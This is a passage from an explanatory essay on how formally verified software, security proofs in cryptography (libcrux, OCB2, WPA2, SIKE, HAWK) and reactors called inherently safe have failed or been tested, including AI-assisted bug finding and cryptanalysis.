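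The search found no memory errors in the application code. Claude, without knowing about the proofs, called the code one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed. However, the search found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23, so the program reserves 23 bytes and tries to read n bytes into them. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 until then.

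Claude also found a crash in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the size of a compressed file from the file's header. The header of a 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes, and the parser would try to reserve that much memory. The *unzip* program checks the listed size first. A similar check in lean-zip would also have stopped the malicious archive from reaching the fault in the runtime.

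Nobody had proved any theorems about the parser. Yet the post describes the stripped code, which included the parser, as "purely the verified code" before it reports the crash. If someone testing a verified program can misjudge which parts are verified, an ordinary user is likely to do so too.

Rust has a similar weak point in the "unsafe" code on which its promise of memory safety depends. In November 2026, *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reported that Microsoft researchers had used AI agents to find memory-safety bugs in Rust's core libraries, on which almost all Rust programs depend. Safe code alone could trigger some of the bugs. People often treat Rust's promise as a guarantee, but it comes from the design of the language and not from a proof about those libraries.

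### The libcrux dispute

The most heated argument about the limits of proofs concerns libcrux, a Rust cryptography library from the verification company Cryspen. Its algorithms include two American standards designed to resist quantum computers, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux's signature code produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on different computers. Some ARM processors have a special instruction that speeds up the hash function SHA-3. For processors without it, libcrux used a hand-written substitute that passed the wrong arguments, and nobody had verified it. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) complains that Cryspen fixed the fault without announcing it, and that an outsider had to file the security advisory. (Symbolic Software's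 posts call the company CE Labs, the name of a spin-off launched in June, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).)

Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software then compared Cryspen's code with the published standards and found the first four new faults in two days in February 2026. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen faults, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code. One of these nine, a byte-order error, caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet.

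Another fault was in hpke-rs, a companion library for encrypted messages. Each message in a session needs a different number, because an attacker who sees two messages encrypted with the same number may be able to read or forge messages. The library counted messages in 32 bits, so the count silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an advisory in a public database of Rust security faults, rates this critical, with a score of 9.3. In a third case, a proved decryption routine correctly reported an error, but the unproved code around it crashed the program instead of passing the error on. The code to pass it on was present but commented out.

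Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) describes a signature check that could never fail. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, certain numbers in a signature must be below 130,994. libcrux used a limit of 262,066 instead, which no signature could break because the format can't hold a number above 131,072. An honest signer never breaks the correct limit, but a dishonest one could produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other software rejected. RustSec's *Incorrect Check of Signer Response Norm During Verification* (2026) confirms the fault.

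Cryspen replied on February 12 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that the library was a pre-release version, and that users must still test and review the rest. He took the blame for the SHA-3 fault, which was in a code path that the test machines never used, and added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far.

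Bhargavan's best evidence came from an older library, HACL*, which Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified code, and added 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, they twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found errors in the unverified C, such as in code for processors that the developers had not tested. Bhargavan helped build HACL* and does not give a full count of the bugs, but the pattern matches the one in the three distributed systems.

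Symbolic Software took the statement about verified code as a challenge. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports three errors in the specification and proofs of ML-KEM. The easiest to follow is about rounding. ML-KEM shortens some numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. It can do the rounding by adding half the divisor first and then dropping the remainder:

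(3329 × x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the formula for shortening. With d = 1 and x = 0, the answer should be 0, but the specification gives 832. The specification also left out a conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial, and a lemma in the proofs wrongly stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit.

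The running code was correct in all three cases, so no user got a wrong answer because of the mistakes. In that sense Bhargavan's statement holds. But correct code cannot match a wrong formula, so a complete attempt to prove that they matched would have failed and exposed the mistake. This did not happen because Cryspen's build system skipped the relevant proofs by default and accepted their conclusions. Yet Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), the library's own description, listed serialization and the generic code for the high-level algorithms as formally verified. Kobeissi's main complaint, that Cryspen had described the boundary wrongly, therefore seems right.

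Even a full run would not have caught a fourth error, which was in the proofs for ML-DSA. The specification of a processor's multiplication instruction took two numbers, x and y, and returned x times x. It was accompanied by rules, accepted without proof, that described multiplication correctly. The prover had no access to the faulty definition and used the rules instead, so Symbolic Software goes too far in concluding that "verified" is an empty word when the axioms are false. Still, nobody should have to trust a foundation that contradicts itself, and testing the definition on 2 × 3 would have revealed the error by returning 4.

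The two sides also argued about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes, accused it of bad faith and then merged the same fixes. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and to report security faults privately, in a post that came before the specification findings and so does not address them. Cryspen fixed the two ML-DSA faults in running code on March 4 and credited their discoverer.

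Cryspen also changed how it informs users. Its *Security Policy* promises an advisory for every release from February 2026 that contains bug fixes, and its *libcrux* now asks people to contact the maintainers before using the library in production. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed in three things that developers can control: how they documented the boundary, whether they ran the proofs automatically, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered.

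### Breaking code on purpose

The Signal team tested its specifications by putting back two old bugs that it had to choose itself. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that changes the program automatically. If the changed program still passes verification, the specification does not require the behaviour that the change removed. The tool alters conditions, blocks updates to stored data and removes whole statements, at random places in functions that the developer selects. They tested whether it could expose IronFleet's missing rule about repeated requests by running it on three functions. It took an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third. The last figure is high because some changes pass only if the tool makes a matching change in another layer of the program.

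The tool can't determine whether an omission matters. For example, a specification can reasonably leave out code that only makes the program faster. But the tool gives the developer a short list of things the proof does not protect, which is much easier to judge than a page of logic.

Fonseca and colleagues also tested the verifier by giving the tools programs that ought to fail and checking that the tools rejected them. This test catches the build tool that passed every program. Running a specification on a few inputs with known answers is also worthwhile, where its language allows it. For example, Cryspen's rounding formula fails on the input 0.

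Together with the fuzzer, these tests form a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The team built the toolkit after finding the bugs, which makes this result less impressive. It misses the stack overflow, the faulty check in the sample program, and a fault that appeared when a user interrupted the verifier. The toolkit's more useful feature is that it doesn't test the proved code. The interface code, specifications and auxiliary tools that contained most of the bugs usually come to a few hundred lines, so a tester can examine them far more thoroughly than a whole system.

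### Where to search, and what an empty search is worth

These results suggest that someone with a month to test a verified system should spend most of it on the specification and on the code where proved and unproved parts meet. The tester should also run the software on every type of processor that its users have, because the SHA-3 fault and many of the HACL* faults appeared only on machines that the developers had not tried. Another week of looking for mistakes in a proved algorithm would probably find less, provided that someone has confirmed that the proofs run.

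The proved parts may still contain faults. The 106 million runs on lean-zip covered a tiny fraction of the possible input files. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know how many bugs they missed, and that three systems and 16 bugs are a small basis for general conclusions. Their failure to find protocol bugs is still meaningful evidence, because they looked specifically for such bugs over many months, with methods that found many faults elsewhere.

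libcrux also shows how quickly a clean result can lose its value. In March 2026 Symbolic Software (2026), by then its harshest critic, tested 15 widely used post-quantum implementations and found two departures from the standards but no security vulnerabilities. libcrux passed. In May, RustSec (2026) published an advisory about libcrux's ML-DSA code for Intel-type processors, which mishandled a rare case and could accept an invalid signature if an attacker had also generated the key. Either the March tests had not reached that case, or the fault was not yet there.

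## Attacks on cryptography that had a security argument

The faults in libcrux were mistakes in implementing schemes that cryptographers considered sound. A correct implementation of an unsound scheme is still insecure. Cryptographers therefore try to support a scheme with a security reduction, a proof that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard.

### What a reduction guarantees

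Suppose an attacking program A can forge signatures. The cryptographer describes a second program, B, which runs A, answers its requests for signatures, and turns A's forgery into a solution to the hard problem. If nobody can solve the problem, nobody can have such an A. A program's *advantage* is its probability of success within a given amount of computing time, and a typical theorem has this form:

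advantage against the scheme ≤ q × advantage against the problem

Here q is often the number of requests A makes. B has to embed the hard problem in one of its q answers before A's forgery shows which answer it depends on. A random choice is right one time in q, so B succeeds about 1/q as often as A.

This factor can greatly weaken the guarantee. If nobody can solve the problem with a probability above 2^-128, and A makes 2^60 requests, the proof shows only that A succeeds with probability at most 2^60 × 2^-128 = 2^-68. One attempt is still very unlikely to succeed, but attackers can make many. Bitcoin miners together try more than 2^68 solutions to their own puzzle every few seconds.

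Cryptographers call a reduction tight if the factor is small and loose if it is large. If a reduction is loose, the proof fails to exclude an attack, though none may exist. To get back to a bound of 2^-128, the designer would need a problem with a bound of 2^-188, which means larger keys and slower software. Many designers instead choose keys as if the factor were 1. They may be right that the factor is an artefact of the proof, but the proof doesn't support their key size.

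### OCB2: a wrong proof

Authenticated encryption hides a message and lets the recipient detect tampering. OCB2, published in 2004 and included in an ISO standard in 2009, did both very quickly and had a security proof. Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed that an attacker who obtained the encryption of a single, mostly known message could forge another that the recipient would accept. That attack did not reveal secret messages, but other researchers extended it the same autumn. The combined paper, *Cryptanalysis of OCB2: Attacks on Authenticity and Confidentiality* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019), includes attacks that recover the full text.

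The proof relied on a theorem about one of OCB2's components. The theorem is true, but it applies only if the surrounding scheme uses the component under certain restrictions, which OCB2 did not always follow. This is a checker gap in which the checkers were people, and they did not notice the mismatch for fourteen years.

Bernstein (2018), who designs competing schemes, called the story "terrifying" but added that OCB2's designer, Phillip Rogaway, had recommended its successor, OCB3, for years. The attacks do not work on OCB3, and Inoue and colleagues proposed repairs to OCB2 that they could prove secure. The proof method was therefore adequate, but nobody had applied it carefully enough.

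A scheme can be secure even if its proof is wrong. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof of OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, and other cryptographers soon proved by a different argument that OAEP is secure with RSA. Researchers also found and fixed a flaw in the proof of GCM, a widely used form of authenticated encryption. *A Note on the Influence of a Zero Length Nonce on GCM* (2026) nonetheless describes an attack that recovers the key if a program encrypts with an empty nonce (a nonce is a number that should differ for every message). The ISO/IEC version of GCM allows an empty nonce, but the American version requires at least one bit, which prevents the attack. A buyer who hears that GCM has a proof therefore also needs to know which standard the product follows.

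### WPA2: two valid proofs with a gap between them

WPA2 protects Wi-Fi connections. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new key. It then encrypts data with that key and a counter whose value must never repeat under the same key.

Researchers proved in 2005 that the WPA2 handshake keeps the key secret, and others proved the encryption method secure. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2017) noted that nobody had found an attack on the handshake in over a decade, apart from password guessing. They then showed that an outsider could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset the message counter. The repeated counter values could expose the data, as with the message counter in hpke-rs.

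The 2005 proof established, as Vanhoef stressed, that the negotiated key stays secret. That theorem is still true, and the attacker never learned the key. The encryption proof was also sound, but it assumed that the counter never repeats. Nobody had proved that the handshake would ensure this, and the attack exploited that omission.

The repair was difficult too. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found variants of the attack that bypassed their own countermeasures, and proposed better ones. According to *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, no formal argument showed that the patches worked, partly because the specification is more than 3,000 pages long and its mechanisms interact subtly. The paper presents the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to reveal the attacks when the countermeasures are left out. It also gives a proof that, with certain countermeasures in place, the keys stay secret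 and the handshake authenticates both sides. Reproducing the attacks resembles the Signal team's test with old bugs, and is good evidence that the model includes what the 2005 model lacked.

### Fiat–Shamir: a real hash function in place of an ideal one

In some interactive cryptographic proofs, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a long computation gave a certain result, without the verifier having to repeat it. The verifier sends random challenges, and a dishonest prover fails because it cannot predict them.

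The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The prover calculates each challenge by applying a hash function to the messages so far, which scrambles them into a short, random-looking number. Anyone can check the finished proof later, which makes the method popular for blockchains. To prove the method secure, cryptographers treat the hash function as a totally random function, an idealisation called the random oracle model.

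A real hash function is a short public program rather than a totally random function. Researchers had long known protocols for which this difference breaks security, but they had designed those protocols to fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed a failure in a protocol that people wanted to use, a standard system based on a protocol called GKR. Whichever hash function the designer chooses, there is some computation for which a prover can produce an acceptable proof of a false result. Modelling the hash function as totally random fails here because a computation can contain the code of a real hash function, and a totally random function has no code.

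Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters. Matthew Green wrote in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that ideal models sometimes create confidence in schemes that are "totally insecure in the real world". Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, found the result exciting in theory but "highly contrived", and expected no practical attacks from it. Both can be right because the risk depends on who chooses the computation. A service that proves results for one fixed program is at less risk than one that accepts programs from strangers.

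### SIKE: a hard problem that turned out to be easy

A large quantum computer could break RSA and most other public-key cryptography in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore run open competitions since 2016 to find replacements. SIKE was a candidate method for two parties to agree on a secret key. To break it, an attacker had to find a secret isogeny, a special kind of map between two elliptic curves.

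SIKE's public keys revealed where a secret map sends certain points, because the two users needed this to agree on a key. The hardness assumption was that the extra information would not help an attacker much. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 to show that this information is enough to recover the map. The attack took about an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

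Maino and Martindale (2022) published a second attack within weeks. They explained that it threatens any isogeny scheme that publishes extra points, as SIKE does, but not CSIDH or SQIsign. The failed assumption was therefore about the extra points, not isogenies in general. The reduction from SIKE to its underlying problem was correct, but it gave no assurance once that problem was broken. NIST's candidates page now includes the SIKE team's acknowledgement that the scheme is insecure and should not be used.

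Cryptographers had studied the method underlying SIKE since 2011. Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody: Discrediting of SIKE shows PQC evaluation process is working* quotes Dustin Moody of NIST as saying he had seen no "cracks" in SIKE's defences before that paper. A hardness assumption can fail without first weakening gradually, so the absence of partial attacks is limited evidence against a sudden break.

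### HAWK: what the proof had assumed

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that reached the third round of a later NIST competition. It uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes a simple grid in disguise, and an attacker who finds the transformation that undoes the disguise can sign as the owner. Cryptographers call finding this transformation the search module lattice isomorphism problem, or smLIP.

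The security proof in *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), the scheme's specification, reduces forgery to a different problem, the "one more shortest vector problem". The attacker receives many short vectors from the disguised grid and has to find another that is not a trivial variation of them. The reduction is tight, losing a factor of about 2^10, so an attacker who could forge HAWK-512 signatures with less than 2^128 units of work could solve the vector problem with less than 2^138.

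At the key sizes the designers chose, however, anyone can solve the vector problem without calculation, because the vector (1, 0) is short enough to count as an answer. The theorem is still true, but it assumes the problem is hard, so it guarantees nothing about HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024. Bos and colleagues write that their choice "makes our reduction vacuous". Larger keys would have fixed this, but small keys were one of HAWK's attractions. The original paper, *Hawk*, had also acknowledged "more aggressive choices" of parameters than its reduction required.

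HAWK's designers used the proof to support the general design, and attack experiments to support the key sizes. They also knew of no way to turn the easy vectors into forgeries. This approach is defensible, and they disclosed it clearly. But someone who hears only that HAWK has a security proof would probably expect it to apply to the keys on offer.

HAWK's team had already changed the definition of the vector problem, after researchers in 2024 found a symmetry of the lattice that solved the original version. The new definition excludes such answers. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, supported the change. They also warned that another suitable symmetry would speed up recovery of the secret key enough to halve its bits of security, though nobody knew how to find one. *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a mailing-list discussion from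 May, quotes NIST's view that a "primary challenge" for HAWK would be understanding its "relatively novel security assumptions".

That July, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found such a symmetry. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the person supervising it was not an expert on lattices. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, gives the computation needed for the attack on the two full sizes, while Anthropic gives it for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a target.

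| Version | Cost of the best known attack before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 logic gates | 2^108 logic gates |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 logic gates | 2^182 logic gates |

The attack roughly halves the size of the lattice problem an attacker has to solve. Reports often describe this as halving HAWK's key strength, but the exponents in the table fall by 28% to 41%. Breaking either full size would still take far too much computation to be practical, but both now fall short of the NIST security levels they were meant to reach, which have thresholds of about 2^143 and 2^272 gates. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a 96-core server should recover a HAWK-256 key in about three hours and 42 minutes. HAWK's team confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme on July 29, the day after the announcement, because the obvious repairs would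 have made it uncompetitive.

The failed assumption was that the best known attack on smLIP was close to the best possible one. Two years of expert review supported it, but no theorem did. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), also by Green, observes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. HAWK's special number system helped keep its keys small, but it also supplied the symmetry. Straznickas and Weis found that the attack does not work on some other number systems or carry over to Falcon, a related scheme based on a different hard problem.

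Another of HAWK's claims failed in 2026 for a simpler reason. Its specification, citing a published analysis, claimed several protections beyond resistance to forgery. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted this for HAWK exactly as specified. By definition, some of these protections must hold even when an attacker chooses the public key, but HAWK's reference software hardly checked whether a key was valid.

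### The refuted 3SUM and shortest-path hypotheses

Some cryptography rests on hypotheses about everyday computing problems. The 3SUM hypothesis is that deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps. A similar hypothesis is that finding the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network takes about n³ steps. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of both. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. It lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

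Ordinary encryption doesn't rely on the assumption that 3SUM or shortest paths has no faster algorithm, but some proof-of-work schemes do. In a proof of work, a computer shows that it has done a certain amount of computation, for example to discourage spam. These schemes came with a proof that anyone who could skip much of the work would have a faster algorithm for 3SUM or shortest paths. The proof is still valid, but because faster algorithms now exist, it no longer shows that skipping the work is impossible. The proof also doesn't provide a way to use those algorithms to cheat.

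The practical loss is tiny. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new 3SUM method would save less than 2% of the steps even if each step took no longer than before. A designer can instead assume that 3SUM takes at least n^1.99 steps, redo the proof, and get almost the same guarantee. But the evidence for the new assumption is weaker. People believed the old one largely because decades of work had produced no improvement of this kind, and nobody knows how far the exponents will fall.

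### Quantum key distribution and the laws of physics

Quantum key distribution seems to avoid hardness assumptions. One user sends single particles of light to the other. An eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs them, causing errors that the users can detect. The security proof therefore covers attackers with unlimited computing power, but it still depends on a model of the equipment.

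In 2010 Lars Lydersen, Vadim Makarov and colleagues tested two commercial quantum key distribution systems, made by ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies. They showed that an outsider could control the light detectors remotely and obtain the whole key without causing suspicious errors. The security proofs had assumed that the detectors responded to single photons as the model described, but the real detectors did not. This was an environment gap rather than an error in quantum mechanics, and someone had to test the real devices to find it.

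The strongest reply from physicists is device-independent key distribution. The users run a statistical check called a Bell test during each session instead of relying on a description of their equipment. If the results at the two ends match more closely than any prearranged instructions would allow, the users can calculate how much secret key they share, however the devices work inside. In 2022 a team led from Oxford took about eight hours to produce 95,628 bits of key this way (roughly 12 kilobytes), so the method is far from everyday use.

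The guarantee still requires that the users choose their measurements at random, that their ordinary computers work correctly, and that nothing secret leaks from their rooms. Jonathan Barrett, Roger Colbeck and Adrian Kent showed in 2013 that a malicious device could store one key and leak it through the public messages of a later session, so reusing equipment can undo the guarantee.

Security agencies have mostly advised against relying on quantum key distribution. The US National Security Agency does not recommend it for national security systems unless its limitations are overcome. The agency's objections include that it doesn't verify who sent a message, needs special equipment, often depends on trusted relay stations, and makes communication easier to block. The agency also distinguishes the theoretical security based on the laws of physics from the more limited security that engineers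 can achieve. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does not endorse the technology for government or military use. In January 2024, agencies from France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden jointly concluded that it suits only niche uses for now, and gave priority to new mathematical schemes.

Supporters of quantum key distribution can point to SIKE and HAWK. An attacker who records ordinary encrypted traffic can wait years for someone to break the mathematics, whereas an attack on a quantum system generally has to happen during the transmission. That is an advantage for secrets that must last for decades, but the detectors still need testing, and users still need another method to authenticate each other.

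### The argument over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began a long dispute in 2004 with their paper *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. They objected to that term because a reduction proves a conditional statement about a model, and they preferred the term "reductionist security argument". They also complained that few people read the proofs closely, that designers ignore the looseness of reductions when choosing key sizes, and that the models omit attacks that matter in practice. One of their examples was OAEP, whose proof had a flaw that went unnoticed for seven years.

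Oded Goldreich, a theorist of cryptography, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such claims. He accused Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding a quarter-century of research. Other cryptographers replied more practically that a designer must define what an attacker can do and what counts as a break in order to write a proof, and that this often exposes weaknesses before the proof is finished. Mihir Bellare and Rogaway had also urged colleagues since the 1990s to state the loss in a reduction as an explicit number, so that readers could take it into account.

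RSA encryption provides some support for the defenders. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an older padding method that had no security proof. The newer method, OAEP, remained unbroken even after its proof was found to be wrong. The critics can cite OCB2, whose proof nobody had checked well enough, and HAWK, whose proof did not cover its keys. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, because neither thinks that a reduction removes the need to attack the hard problem. Koblitz and Menezes seem right to object to the name "provably secure", because it omits the condition that the problem is hard.

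### Why proofs and public attacks go together

If a security reduction is correct and its model fits, attackers can concentrate on one mathematical problem instead of every way of misusing the scheme. The reduction can't show that the problem is hard, and nobody has an unconditional proof of hardness for the problems behind practical public-key schemes. The main evidence that they are hard is that capable people have tried to solve them and failed.

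NIST publishes candidates in full and invites the public to attack them. Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, also encouraged people to look for errors in the schemes' specifications and security proofs. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* lists HAWK among the nine that remained after 18 months of evaluation, but HAWK was broken within three months of that announcement. A supporter of the process would count this as a success, since SIKE and HAWK were both broken before they became standards, whereas OCB2 had been in a standard for nine years when it was broken.

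Attempts to break a scheme can justify trust in it even when it has no reduction to a famous hard problem. AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, has been a US standard since 2001. It scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and researchers measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, but the attacker would still need about 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under the same key, far too many to be practical. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* adds that ciphers like AES can be deliberately messy, whereas public-key schemes need mathematical structure that an attacker may learn to exploit. Green thinks too few people have studied even the older public-key problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found.

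Surviving for a year is better evidence of a scheme's security when more effort went into attacking it. HAWK survived two years of human review before an AI system exposed its weakness in 60 hours of work. The Hacker News reports that five AI models broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes in CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks released in July 2026, and six to twelve of the full-strength ones. A scheme that withstands sustained attacks by such models will have better evidence of its security than HAWK had.

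Competition organisers will also need people to check the attacks. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent nearly a month becoming confident in the AES result, because the attack is too large for anyone to run. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because HAWK's designers had published a version small enough to break. Anyone can generate a HAWK-256 key, run the program and see whether the recovered key signs a message.

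## Physical tests of reactors and plants called inherently safe

Engineers have several times deliberately switched off a working reactor's cooling to test whether it was as safe as its designers believed. Such tests cost more than an attack on a HAWK-256 key, which anyone with a server can attempt.

Reactors called inherently safe may be inherently safe, passively safe or a mixture of both. Inherent safety relies only on materials and physical laws, such as the fact that metal always expands when heated. A passive system needs no outside power or operator, but it may still need a valve to open, for example, and valves can stick.

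### How heat can stop a chain reaction

In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases heat and more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. Power stays steady when each split causes exactly one more. Heat can push that number below one in two main ways. Hot uranium-238, which makes up most of the fuel, absorbs more neutrons, an effect called Doppler broadening. The fuel and the metal around it also expand, so more neutrons escape. In a suitable design, the heat from a loss of cooling therefore stops the chain reaction.

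The core still produces heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive fragments of split nuclei keep decaying. At the moment of shutdown, they give off about 6–7% of full power. In a reactor that produces 200 megawatts (MW) of heat, that is roughly 13 MW, falling to about 2 MW after an hour and 1 MW after a day. This heat has to leave by conduction, radiation or natural circulation, in which warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks. If it can't, the fuel may overheat hours after shutdown.

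Small reactors have an advantage in losing heat. A core twice as wide in every direction, with the same power per litre, produces eight times the heat but has only four times the surface to lose it through. A claim of inherent safety thus depends on how strongly heat slows the chain reaction, how much power each litre produces, how easily heat gets out, and how hot the fuel can become before it leaks. Engineers can measure all of these, and a new fuel or a bigger core changes them.

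### EBR-II, April 1986

Experimental Breeder Reactor II in Idaho produced up to 62.5 MW of heat from metal fuel in a pool of liquid sodium. On April 3, 1986, its operators ran two tests from full power in front of about 60 visitors. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden et al., 1987) describes what the operators switched off.

In the pump test, the operators cut the electricity to the main pumps that push sodium through the core. They had bypassed the automatic shutdowns, called scrams, that normally respond to a loss of flow. A small auxiliary pump kept running on a battery. In the heat-removal test, they stopped the loop that carries heat from the pool to the steam generator and kept the backup coolers from opening. Both times the reactor shut down without damage. According to Argonne National Laboratory, which ran the reactor, temperatures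 settled near their normal level within ten minutes.

Before the pump test, the team calculated that the metal casing of the hottest fuel pin might reach as much as 802 °C, allowing for uncertainty. The usual limit for such events was 715 °C, so they first tested how long fuel could survive above that temperature by heating it until it failed. During the pump test, an instrumented fuel assembly recorded coolant temperatures close to the main prediction.

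The result of the heat-removal test follows from a short calculation. Engineers measure reactivity, the tendency of a chain reaction to grow or shrink, in units called dollars. As EBR-II went from full power to zero, its fuel cooled, which added 0.30 dollars. Each extra degree Celsius in the sodium entering the core took away about 0.0072 dollars. The power should therefore reach zero once that sodium has warmed by

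0.30 / 0.0072 ≈ 42 °C

This matches what happened, and the temperature at the top of the core fell. Most power reactors use uranium oxide, which conducts heat poorly and so runs hotter inside. The first number is therefore larger for oxide fuel, and if it were 0.90, the sodium would have to warm by 125 °C. EBR-II's success is good evidence for metal-fuelled reactors of similar design but much weaker evidence for oxide-fuelled ones.

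The result of the pump test also depended on how slowly the pumps stopped. The team had changed the controls so that heavy motor-generators kept the pumps turning for about 95 seconds. In another full-power test, they let the pumps slow down over 300 seconds and predicted a peak of only 672 °C, even with the auxiliary pump off. If both pumps had stopped abruptly at high power, the reactor would have needed a scram to stay within its temperature limits. The team kept a special scram ready in case the sodium got too hot.

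The tests did not cover a control rod sliding out of the core by mistake. Planchon and colleagues found that withdrawing a rod could easily overpower the natural feedback, so they disconnected the motors that move the rods and left such accidents to later experiments.

Critics had objected that nobody could test inherent safety directly without risking serious damage to the reactor. The EBR-II team answered this objection well by running 19 loss-of-flow tests, starting at 16.7% power and comparing each result with its prediction before going further. The team wanted the heat-removal tests to show that EBR-II did not need its automatic protection against that type of accident. The case for this is strong, although a few successful tests aren't enough to determine how often equipment fails. The team still suggested keeping simpler scrams as a backup in future reactors.

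### Gas-cooled reactors in China and Japan

EBR-II and the gas-cooled reactors used for similar tests were small. The Chemical Engineer's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* lists the largest of the gas-cooled reactors at 45 MW. China's HTR-PM, at Shidaowan in Shandong province, has two helium-cooled reactors of 200 MW each. Its fuel is thousands of tiny uranium particles, coated in carbon and ceramic and packed into balls.

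Engineers from Tsinghua University tested one reactor in August 2023 and the other in September, each at 200 MW. They switched off power to the cooling and let the heat escape naturally. IFLScience reports that the core reached a stable temperature within 35 hours. In *Joule* in 2024, the team called this the first proof of inherent safety at commercial scale. Their evidence was the fall in nuclear power and the temperatures in different parts of the reactor's structure, so the temperature of the hottest fuel ball has to be estimated with a model.

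New Atlas summed up the design with "it can't melt down". That may well be true, but fuel can leak radioactive material without melting, and people near a reactor care about whether that material gets out. The Chinese tests removed the cooling but did not let in air or steam, which can enter through a broken pipe and attack hot graphite. GRS, Germany's reactor safety organisation, rightly put a question mark after "an inherently safe reactor" in *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*.

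Japan's HTTR, a 30 MW research reactor, went through a harsher test in one respect. On March 27, 2024, operators stopped all the helium circulators at full power and kept the control rods from going in. The core warmed briefly, and then the power fell to about zero. However, the system that cools the outside of the reactor vessel stayed on. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Results of safety demonstration tests* shows that operators had switched off both the circulators and that cooling system in 2022, but only at 30% power.

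### The boron problem in NuScale's design

The designers of a passive system can overlook a possible accident, as happened with a small reactor from the Oregon company NuScale. Its modules sit in a large pool of water, and natural circulation cools the core without pumps. In an emergency, valves open when the power fails. Steam then leaves the reactor vessel, condenses on the cold wall of the surrounding steel container, and flows back to the core as water.

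NuScale's design works only if at least one of three upper valves and at least one of two lower valves open, so its safety is passive but not fully inherent. NuScale applied for approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in December 2016, before it had finished testing the valve system. The tests led to many changes, according to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022).

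The overlooked accident involved boron, which NuScale dissolves in the cooling water because it absorbs neutrons. When the water boils, the boron stays behind, and the steam condenses into almost pure water. This water collects in the downcomer, the passage outside the core that carries water back to the bottom. If something suddenly pushes it into the core, the chain reaction can restart in a surge that damages the fuel.

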